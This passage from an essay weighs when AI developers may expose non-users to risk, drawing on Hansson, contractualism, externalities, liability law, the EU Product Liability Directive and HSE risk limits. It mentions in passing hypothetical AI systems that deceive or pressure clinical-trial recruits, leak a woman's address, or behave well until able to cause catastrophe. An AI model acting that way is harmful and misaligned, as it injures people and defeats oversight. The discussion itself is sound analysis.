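Hansson says what such a reason would look like. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions and asks when something overrides it. He tries five rules, each meant to repair the one before:

1. *The benefit to somebody outweighs the risk.* This lets one person suffer for another's gain.
2. *The benefit to the exposed person outweighs the risk.* A stranger's driving does nothing for me, so this would stop traffic.
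3. *The exposed person benefits from a system in which several people run the same risk.* Drivers can now exchange one kind of risk for the same kind, but not for a different one.
4. *The exposed person benefits from a social system of risk-taking.* I may live beside a factory whose product I never buy, while somebody beside a distant factory runs a risk to make something I use.
5. *That system is also equitable.* Without this condition, a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to people who are only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

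Hansson offers the fifth rule as a preliminary proposal. Its main weakness is that developers can define the "system" as broadly as they want. The seller of a voice cloner could say that the grandmother benefits from modern technology, including her medicines and her phone, and that the cloner is part of that system. But Hansson requires a reason for exposing this particular person to the extra risk, and benefits she would get without the cloner, such as her medicines, don't provide one.

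A developer would have to identify who gains from the office agent. Tenants may gain if landlords answer repair requests faster. But home-care patients, a tiny share of the people the agent deals with, may suffer half the serious harms. Unless the agent makes their care noticeably better, that arrangement is hard to call equitable. The rule doesn't define how large a share is fair, so people will still disagree about less extreme cases.

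### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives a more exact way to compare the claims of exposed people. Under contractualism, an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The theory compares people's complaints one by one and does not add them up. A million headaches therefore cannot outweigh one person's death, because nobody with a headache has as strong a complaint as the person who would die.

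Risk makes this harder to apply, because an individual's complaint can depend on what she might suffer or on what she does suffer. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains the difference with an example from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

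The ex ante view compares prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0:

First vaccine: 8 for every child

Second vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99 for every child

Each child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick would choose it. He can tell every parent that it was the best choice for their child. The ex post view compares how the worst-off child fares under each vaccine. Among a million children, at least one is practically certain to die if given the second vaccine, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so this view favours the first vaccine. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his position, and credited Frick's work.

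Rüger objects with a case about hostages. A villain has put 26 people in glass boxes. You can let him shoot the one person whose glass will not stop a bullet, or let him shoot at the other 25, whose glass will save them but disfigure them, which lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism tells you to save her. Now make the boxes opaque. The prospects of each hostage are:

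Shoot at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62

Shoot at the other boxes: 25/26 × 9.5 + 1/26 × 10 ≈ 9.52

Once the glass is painted, everyone has better prospects if the villain kills the person in the weak box, so the ex ante view permits it. Rüger cannot see why painting the glass should make it permissible to kill Zeta, and argues that contractualists should improve the ex post view instead. Frick could answer that every hostage, including Zeta, would have chosen the shot at the weak box beforehand. That reply has some force, but less if the paint is wiped off and everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box.

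This matters for a release because a developer partly controls how much it knows. Home-care patients have a much stronger complaint than other non-users, but only if the developer estimates harm separately for each group. Under a crude ex ante test, the developer would therefore benefit from not investigating. Frick's defence of acting in ignorance refers to "justifiable limits" on what people must spend to find out more, so a developer that could easily check its own logs can't rely on this defence.

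*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts complaints by objective risk rather than by what the decision-maker knows. If objective risk exists, this would remove the reward for ignorance. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level, and he warns against making a moral theory depend on them.

The vaccine example is also an easier case than most releases, because the same children run the risk and receive the benefit. The office agent slightly worsens the prospects of a non-user who gains nothing from it. The ex ante view may still permit the release, since a user who would lose hundreds of hours of help a year without it may have a stronger individual complaint than someone who faces a one-in-5-million chance of harm. But the developer can no longer say that it did what was best for everyone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*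 raises the further problem that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of a socially useful but risky practice should receive compensation. If nobody had a strong enough complaint beforehand, it is unclear why the person who is later injured has one.

### Adding up the total

The remaining view, the usual one in professional risk analysis, is that a risk is acceptable if the total expected benefits exceed the total expected harms. This view has an advantage when the numbers are large. Hansson, who opposes it as a general rule, gives the example of a region that expects 400 road deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. Making them compulsory will save about 100 people every year, whoever they turn out to be.

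Hansson's counterexample is a gas leak in a factory. The manager can either send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so minimising expected deaths favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

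A defender of totals can reply that about ten neighbours will die because of that refusal, and that they are just as real even though nobody knows their names. I don't expect everyone to agree about this case, but it shows that the total leaves out consent. Most people would feel quite differently about sending the repairman if he volunteered, even though the expected deaths would be the same.

### One person or a million

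The views are easier to compare if two releases bring the same benefits and the same expected number of deaths. One is certain to kill a particular, known person. The other exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each. Both have an expected toll of one:

1 × 1 = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

| View | One known person will die | A million people each face one in a million |
|---|---|---|
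| Consent without exceptions | Wrong unless that person agrees | Wrong unless all million agree |
| Nozick | Wrong, because people fear such acts and nobody can compensate the victim | Perhaps permissible with compensation, if the benefits are great enough |
| Rights against risk | Violates a right | May only infringe a right, if there is a sufficient reason |
| Hansson | Wrong, because no system that kills her works to her advantage | Permissible if the system is equitable and benefits each of them |
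| Contractualism, ex ante | One complaint against certain death | A million complaints, each a millionth as strong |
| Contractualism, ex post | One person with a complaint about dying | Much the same complaint, if somebody dies |
| Totals | One expected death | One expected death, so no difference |

Most of the views therefore favour spreading the risk. The ex post view and the practice of adding up expected deaths give the least reason to do so. Ex post contractualists focus on the person who dies, regardless of how many others were lucky. Adding up expected deaths gives a total for the whole group, and it makes no difference who is in it.

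*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) examines a related tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all.

A one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a million people can also take several forms. If the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person dies. If the system works like a lottery with one losing ticket, exactly one person is certain to die. If everyone's risk comes from a single event, such as the failure of a shared water supply, there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all die. In every case, the expected number of deaths is one and each person faces the same risk.

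The total and the ex ante view therefore treat these cases alike, but the ex post view distinguishes them. On the ex post view, the lottery looks almost as bad as killing the known person, because somebody is certain to have the same complaint. The shared water supply is harder to judge, because probably nobody will ever have a complaint. Hansson notes that the practical case for using expected values depends on good and bad luck evening out over many decisions, which never happens with extreme events such as a nuclear war. Expected values are thus better suited to judging an office agent that makes scattered mistakes than one that could shut down every hospital in a region at once.

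Sometimes nobody can identify the victims even after the harm has occurred. Hansson compares two chemicals, each of which makes 5 out of 1,000 exposed people ill. One causes a cancer that is otherwise almost unknown, so doctors can identify the victims. The other raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which 5 patients would have stayed healthy. Hiring software is like the second chemical if it wrongly rejects a few more good applicants than a human recruiter would, because no applicant can show that she is one of the extra rejections. That makes compensation difficult, but it is not a reason to give the harm less weight.

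### Substitutes for asking everyone

Since nobody can ask every non-user, a developer may look for something that does part of the work of consent.

A developer might appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions. Perhaps a reasonable person would accept a one-in-5-million risk in return for cheaper services. Hansson replies that reasonable people follow different rules under uncertainty. Someone who wants the best average outcome will take gambles that someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome will refuse. If we assume that everybody follows the same rule, that rule alone determines whether they would accept the risk, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. Hypothetical consent is still useful as a check. If a developer can't think of any terms on which a home-care patient could sensibly accept the agent, it has reason to doubt that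 exposing the patient to the risk is justified.

Elected bodies can authorise a risk on behalf of the people they represent, as they do when they license drivers. Nozick observes that a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough empty chambers. We allow the railway because it is valuable, so somebody has to judge what is valuable enough. Voters can remove a legislature that judges badly, but not a company's management. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue in *Ethical risk for AI* that people exposed to an AI system without a say in it depend on those who decide, which puts them at risk of domination. They answer that decision-makers have ethical responsibilities towards everyone they affect. That is right, but a responsibility nobody can enforce protects people less than a vote does.

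Authorisation by a legislature also has gaps. A legislature represents only its own voters, but an AI agent working in an Ohio office can ruin a supplier in Kenya. A majority can vote to put the risk on a minority, so a vote doesn't settle Hansson's question about fairness. And a legislature that has never considered a product has not authorised it just because it hasn't banned it.

Notice with a right to object works when the developer can act on one person's objection, for example by deleting her photographs from a face-recognition database or routing a tenant's messages to a human. But a developer can't exempt a pedestrian from a self-driving car that uses her street, and the future victim of a fraud has no reason to read a voice-cloning developer's website. Silence is also not agreement. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, valid consent requires a competent person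 who acts voluntarily and understands what she is authorising, and a person who never saw the notice lacks that understanding. A right to object is still worth offering because it gives some control to the people who use it.

Polls are the weakest substitute for consent. If a survey finds that most adults in a country think AI is developing too fast, they haven't thereby refused consent to the office agent. The question is about the pace of AI in general, and someone who thinks it is too fast may still be happy for her doctor to use an agent. Nor would most people have consented by saying that the pace was fine. Respondents don't think they are authorising anything, haven't been told the risks of a particular product, and can't agree on behalf of people who answer differently or live in other countries. Legislators should still use the result as good evidence of what voters want.

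Santa Clara University's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* notes that engineering ethicists have discussed consent by a whole society for more than a decade without much effect on practice. The term "societal informed consent" is probably part of the reason, because it suggests that a society can sign a form as a patient does. A society can instead decide through institutions that people can challenge.

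### Bystanders in medical research

Medicine has some of the strictest consent rules of any field, but they mostly protect participants. Under US federal regulations, a human subject is, roughly, someone whom researchers study directly or through identifiable data or samples. Suppose a man joins a trial of a live vaccine that can spread to his wife. If nobody studies her, she is not a subject, and the researchers don't need her consent. The regulations require ethics committees to weigh the risks to subjects against the expected benefits, but they don't expressly require committees to weigh the risks to her.

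Some reviewers consider bystanders anyway. In 2017 an ethics panel advised two US research institutes on whether scientists could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. Volunteers who consented could still infect sexual partners who had not, and an infection during pregnancy can cause severe brain damage in the child. The panel concluded that such a trial could be ethical in principle but was premature, partly because the risk to third parties was uncertain.

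The treatment of research participants who cannot consent may be a better model. When a study offers these participants no benefit of their own, international guidelines generally allow only minimal risk, or slightly more if the research is important enough. The guidelines reject the view of some utilitarians that any level of risk to such participants is acceptable if the expected benefit to others is large enough. Bystanders have not agreed to the risk either, so it would be odd to protect them less than these participants.

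As in research trials, a developer could ask or warn the people it can identify, such as the colleagues of a pilot customer, and limit the risk everyone else faces. But a trial usually needs approval from a committee that doesn't profit from the result. A commercial release often has no such reviewer, so a developer that adopted only the "minimal risk" standard would decide for itself what counts as minimal.

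### Consent to catastrophic AI risk

The consent argument has received most attention in discussions of AI that might kill everyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that governments are letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). He called this a total dereliction of duty. He also said in an interview, summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, that the companies do this "without our permission".

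The paralysis objection doesn't defeat Russell's complaint in New Delhi, because his complaint was about governments. He can accept that no company could get consent from eight billion people and still hold that a public authority should have decided. Häggström explicitly takes this position. He agrees that individual vetoes would halt technological progress, and asks instead for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

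Several of the other answers are also less useful here than for ordinary products. Compensation is pointless if nobody is left to pay or receive it. Fairness is less of an issue than with a voice cloner, because developers and users would die along with everyone else. The remaining issues are non-users' lack of any say in the decision and whether the benefits are worth the risk. The industry expects great advances in medical research and productivity.

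Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development, because other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might help avert them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at the 35th release.

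A simpler problem with using the figure to defend a release is that Aaronson offers the 2% as his own judgement, and he can accept that risk only for himself.

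## Harm to non-users as a cost the developer does not bear

A developer can have a good reason to expose non-users to risk and still do too little to protect them, because most of the loss from an accident falls on somebody else. Suppose the developer of the office agent can buy a better monitoring system for $30 million a year, and the system would prevent 10 of the 20 serious harms the developer expects. Suppose also that each serious harm costs $5 million, counting medical care, lost earnings and the victim's suffering.

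The developer doesn't expect to pay for all ten. Some victims never learn that software cancelled the home-care visit, and others can't prove it or can't afford a lawyer. Suppose it ends up paying for one in five:

Value of the safeguard to society: 10 × $5 million = $50 million a year

Value to the developer: 1/5 × $50 million = $10 million a year

Cost: $30 million a year

The safeguard would leave society $20 million better off but the developer $20 million worse off, so a developer that considers only its profits won't buy it. Such a developer would buy the safeguard only if it expected to pay for at least three-fifths of the harm.

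In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. Its orders affect what a vendor and a rival earn and, if the supplies matter for safety, how much risk workers face. None of these people helped authorise the agent, and it can place forty orders before anyone looks, which a clerk would be unlikely to do.

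Externalities also distort the decision to release. The office agent's 20 serious harms cost $100 million a year, of which the developer pays $20 million. If the developer and its users together gain $60 million before damages, they will go ahead with the release, although society as a whole loses $40 million.

### Bargaining and taxes

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the people affected by an activity would agree on the most valuable outcome, whoever held the legal right. The people who would gain from the safeguard could offer the developer $25 million towards it. Together with the $10 million the developer would save in damages, this would more than cover the safeguard's cost, and the people contributing would also be better off.

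But the agent deals with 100 million people, who would gain an average of 50 cents a year. Collecting their contributions would cost more than they would gain, and each person would do best to let the others pay. Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive, so he thought it mattered which party the law gives the right to.

Bargaining is more likely to work with home-care patients. If 50,000 of them would have suffered half of the harms that the safeguard prevents, it is worth $500 a year to each of them, enough to interest a patients' organisation. But sick people would then be paying a company not to hurt them. If the developer instead had to buy everyone's agreement, each of the 100 million people would have a veto.

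A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges whoever causes a harm an amount equal to the harm. The office agent's $100 million in harm comes to 5 cents for each of its 2 billion tasks. A flat tax of 5 cents would discourage trivial tasks but give the developer no reason to buy the safeguard, because it would owe the same amount per task with or without it. If the rate fell to 2.5 cents for an agent with the safeguard, the developer would save $50 million in tax by spending $30 million on the safeguard.

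To set those rates, a tax authority has to know how much harm the agent does with and without the safeguard, which no affordable test can measure. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) compares AI with carbon emissions. Governments can measure a ton of carbon dioxide and estimate how much it adds to climate risk, but they can hardly trace a particular flood to one emitter. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace but each decision's contribution to the risk to be harder to determine, so he prefers liability to a tax. A tax is still better for harms that nobody can trace, though victims get nothing unless the government pays them out of the revenue.

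### Liability

A court that awards damages doesn't need to forecast a harm rate, because the harm has already happened. How much the developer pays depends on the legal rule.

Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A court might well find it careless to leave out a $30 million safeguard that prevents $50 million of harm. The victim can make that argument if the safeguard is well established, but has little to support it if the developer would have had to invent the safeguard. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds that courts examine conduct narrowly. If he hits someone with his SUV, a court will consider whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. He thinks a developer that does all the standard testing is similarly unlikely to be liable when someone bypasses its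 safeguards to run a huge scam.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and Weil wants courts to extend it to the most advanced AI. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for new safeguards, and to hold back a release that no known safeguard makes safe.

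Neither rule helps if the victim can't find out who is responsible. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it, an externality "can be internalised only if it can be traced to an actor", so liability depends on records that connect an agent's decisions to its actions. Courts could partly make up for missing claims by raising the damages. If only two of ten victims recover anything, awarding each of them $25 million would cost the developer as much as paying all ten $5 million. The developer would then buy the safeguard, but the other eight victims would still get nothing.

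Some harms have no identifiable cause or, like the wrongful rejections that hiring software adds, no identifiable victims. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over election interference or misinformation. He also describes a case in which one company publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, a leading laboratory rushes out a product to stay ahead, and that product hurts someone. A lawsuit against the first company would have little chance of succeeding, even though publishing the model added to the danger.

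### Harms too large for the developer to pay

Liability also fails to make the developer bear the full cost of harm when the damages exceed what the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can take no more than $30,000, so that person has no more financial reason to prevent $100,000 of harm than to prevent $30,000 of harm.

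In his model, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, is as small as possible. A strictly liable, risk-neutral firm with assets smaller than the harm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The less it owns, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

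Suppose the office agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of shutting down a region's hospitals, which would cost $20 billion, and the developer is worth $1 billion. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $1 million because it can't pay more than it is worth. A precaution that costs $5 million and halves the chance is worth $10 million to society but only $500,000 to the developer. The developer's expected payment and the precaution's value to it would be the same if the possible harm were $200 billion.

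Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule. A firm that takes due care pays nothing after an accident under negligence, while under strict liability taking care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. This counts against strict liability for a start-up with few assets, but less so for a company that could pay for most of the accidents it might cause.

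Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay each claim. Few firms with small assets would buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that requiring insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. The requirement can also shut out firms that would have done more good than harm but can't afford the insurance.

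An insurer could easily check whether the developer has installed the office agent's monitoring system, but judging how well the system works is much harder, even for the developer. If the premium doesn't reflect the quality of the safeguard, the developer has less reason to improve it than it would have without insurance.

Existing insurance may already cover ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, but it treats catastrophes as a separate problem. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would duplicate coverage and raise total insurance costs, perhaps by more than the added safety is worth to the people it is meant to protect. This concern is weaker for non-users of a single product,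 because its users pay most of any increase in its price. But if every business runs on AI agents, non-users will also pay through higher prices for other goods and services.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

The worst outcomes from AI would cost more than any insurer could pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes making developers pay earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

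His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, has trouble recruiting people honestly and tricks or pressures them into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

$2 billion ÷ 100 victims = $20 million each in punitive damages

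The developer would pay for the risk while it is still in business and has money. It would also have a reason to avoid that risk, which is the purpose of the scheme.

The $2 billion is the right amount only if such a deployment nearly always leads to a lawsuit before any catastrophe. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Weil similarly argues that if there were 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, courts could make developers pay for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss, but only up to ten times larger if there were ten. These warning accidents might be rare if a system behaved well until it could do great damage, and in that case he would consider requiring government approval before release.

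Existing law is also an obstacle. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards many times larger than the ordinary damages; here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could change this. A jury would still have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%, which changes the award tenfold. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and before any failure has given them evidence about the system. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

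### Suing without having bought the product

All of this assumes that a non-user can sue without a contract, which product liability law allows. The leading American case on bystanders is the California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969).

In April 1962, Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon that she and her husband had bought the month before. A witness saw sparks under the car, as though a piece of metal had dropped onto the road. The car swerved across the road and struck Anna Waters's vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had probably come loose and that neither normal wear nor the driver could have caused this. The trial court dismissed both women's claims before the case reached the jury.

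The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a bystander can recover from the manufacturer and the retailer without proving fault if a defect caused the injury. It added that bystanders should have, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect the car and choose a reputable maker, while a bystander like Waters has no chance to do so.

The case has limits when applied to AI. A loose drive shaft is a manufacturing defect, while an agent that sends a woman's address to her ex-husband more likely has a design defect. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an influential 1998 legal guide moved the test for design defects towards a comparison of risks and benefits that resembles negligence. Someone harmed by a voice-cloning product would have to argue that it should have had better safeguards, even though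 it worked as intended.

The system also has to count as a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes courts that are starting to treat AI systems as products, including one that let a claim against a chatbot developer proceed. *Elmore* was about physical injury, so it would help a home-care patient more than a supplier whose invoice the agent lost.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives any natural person harmed by a defective product a right to compensation, whether or not that person bought or used it. It expressly covers software. DataGuidance, a legal information service, points to a passage in the preamble under which AI developers count as manufacturers. Member states must have national rules in force by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market from that date. Earlier products remain under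 the 1985 directive.

Several provisions deal with problems that non-users face:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
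- A developer's liability for a defect does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage.
- A contract cannot limit what the developer owes the injured person.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and loss of non-professional data. A grandmother who sends her savings to a fraudster has probably suffered none of these unless the fraud also makes her ill. The same is largely true of a rejected job applicant. A business can't claim as an injured person.

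Developers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. Since researchers don't fully understand how large AI models work, developers will probably use this defence often. Free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

### American proposals

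Non-users in the United States have no comparable federal right. The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on whether the company that built an agent or the customer that deployed it pays when the agent causes harm.

Members of Congress had proposed several alternatives by mid-October 2026, but none had become law. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals sue in federal court. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn and strict liability among the possible claims against developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is the most directly relevant to non-users. It would make it easier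 for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

Other senators have been working on a general duty of care for AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create such a duty, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws. Non-users could be worse off if the final wording also removed claims they can now bring under state law.

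A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators liable, under civil and criminal law, for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley proposed holding developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

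A developer that rejects a $30 million safeguard because of its cost may be negligent, but a court would find it harder to call that reckless. A recklessness standard alone might therefore leave the office agent unchanged.

### Benefits to people who didn't buy the agent

A developer that pays for every harm to non-users but earns nothing from the benefits to them may release too little. The office agent causes 20 serious harms a year, but the human assistants it replaces would have caused 15, so its marginal risk is only 5 harms, or $25 million. A strictly liable developer would still owe $100 million for all 20.

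This partly corrects itself if offices also have to pay for their human assistants' mistakes. Customers who switch to the agent would then save a total of $75 million in damages, so they would pay more for it. But if the law is strict about software and lenient about people, this correction doesn't happen, and liability could keep a safer system off the market.

Other benefits are not reflected in the price. Tenants may get repairs sooner because their landlord uses an agent, but they don't pay the developer for it. Weil thinks governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave others to bear their risks. He allows an exception where the benefits lost because of liability would outweigh the harm it prevents and there is no better way to reward those benefits. His general rule seems right for the office agent, because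 excusing the developer from damages would save it the most money where it had done the most harm, and would not pay it anything extra for speeding up repairs.

### Whether paying for a harm makes it acceptable

Suppose the remedies worked perfectly, and the developer bought the monitoring system and paid $5 million for every serious harm that remained. Another safeguard would prevent the remaining ten serious harms a year, but it costs $60 million a year. The developer declines it, because compensating for those harms costs only $50 million. Ten people are still seriously hurt each year, and one of them dies. Because the developer pays every claim in full, the theory of externalities gives no reason to object to this outcome.

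Many people would object that the developer knew about ten people would be badly hurt, could have prevented it, and decided that paying was cheaper. Putting a price on the harm makes it look like a purchase, though the person who died never agreed to it. A price can also change how people think about what they are doing. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy.

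An economist can reply that paying damages does not buy permission to cause harm. Courts can still order a company to stop, legislatures can ban a product, and prosecutors can charge people who hurt others on purpose. Damages cover the accidents that remain when an activity is legal, and nearly every legal activity causes some. A developer that turns down the $60 million safeguard has also implicitly valued a serious harm at less than $6 million, and one that expects to pay for a fifth of the harm acts as if the figure were $1 million. Spending the $60 million on ambulances might also save more people.

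The reply is a good defence of making developers pay, since non-users are worse off when harming them is cheap, but it doesn't show that payment is enough. Damages can't compensate someone who has died, as Nozick conceded, and a home-care patient with a one-in-5,000 chance of serious harm may reasonably object to that risk even if the developer settles claims promptly. Meeting her objection would require a limit on the risk itself, which the developer couldn't exceed by paying.

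## Setting a limit on the risk non-users may bear

The home-care patient who objects to her one-in-5,000 chance of serious harm wants a cap on the risk any non-user may bear, however much other people gain. A developer has two less strict options. It can release the agent if the benefits to users exceed the harm to non-users, or it can make the same comparison after multiplying the harm to non-users by a weight greater than one.

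Suppose a more useful version of the office agent is worth $300 million a year to its users and still does $100 million of harm to non-users. With a weight of *w* on that harm:

Net benefit = $300 million − *w* × $100 million

The release passes as long as *w* is below 3. A weight of 2 leaves $100 million to spare, and a weight of 4 leaves a $100 million shortfall. Under a cap, the $300 million doesn't matter. The developer has to find out how much risk the most exposed patients face and, if that risk is above the limit, reduce it or keep the agent away from them.

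### The case for each rule

Under a plain total, a broken hip counts the same no matter who suffers it, and money goes where it prevents the most injuries. But the $300 million may be only 10 million users each saving $30 worth of time, and enough such savings can outweigh any number of deaths.

A weight reflects that users chose the agent and get most of the benefit. Some people might also want a weight because developers seldom hear about harm to non-users, so the $100 million estimate is probably too low. Correcting the estimate itself is better, because readers can check the correction, and a weight that covers both reasons may count the missing harm twice. The main difficulty is that nobody has a good way to choose between a weight of 2 and a weight of 4, and in this example the choice decides whether the agent passes. A weight also doesn't protect any particular person. If the benefit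 to users rose to $500 million, the agent would pass even with a weight of 4, though the patients would be in the same danger.

A cap protects each person, as the arguments about rights and fairness require, but it can also be wasteful. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how it makes decisions. It warns that caps can push regulators towards unrealistic worst-case scenarios, which alarms the public and makes safety cost more than it is worth. It also objects that relying on totals puts no upper limit on risk.

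HSE therefore uses both. Above an upper limit, it treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below a much lower limit, it usually requires further precautions only if they are reasonably practicable. Between the two limits, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP: whoever creates the risk must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

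That middle rule has a similar effect to giving harm extra weight. The developer in the previous section declined a $60 million safeguard because it would prevent only $50 million of harm. Under HSE's approach, the developer would have to buy it, because a cost 1.2 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion.

### Individual and collective risk

A cap can apply to individual risk, which is one person's chance of harm, or to collective risk, the expected total. The office agent causes about 2 deaths a year among the 100 million people it deals with:

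2 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 50 million each

If the developer also counted everyone whose name appears in its users' files, it might reach 500 million people, and the average would fall to 4 in a billion without making anyone safer. But suppose both deaths occur among 20,000 home-care patients who need a daily visit for their insulin:

2 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 10,000 each

The collective risk is 2 deaths a year in all three calculations. An average obscures the patients' risk, so the developer should apply an individual limit to the most exposed group it can identify.

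A limit on individual risk alone isn't enough. If the limit were a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and the agent exposed 100 million people to that risk, it could kill 10,000 of them a year without exceeding anyone's limit. But a limit on collective risk alone would allow the whole permitted risk to fall on one person.

Other industries usually define the exposed group by distance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that American nuclear regulators consider individuals within 1 mile of a power plant and the wider population within 50 miles. Distance doesn't determine who an office agent can harm, so its developer has to define groups by how much they depend on the agent's work. There is a precedent for giving some groups extra protection, since American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals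 and prisons.

### Limits in British industry and American spaceflight

HSE sets the upper limit for workers at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk "in the wider interest of society". For both groups, HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

By these figures, the average person who deals with the office agent bears a risk one-fiftieth of the lower boundary. The risk to the 20,000 insulin patients is at the upper limit, and one more death a year would put it over.

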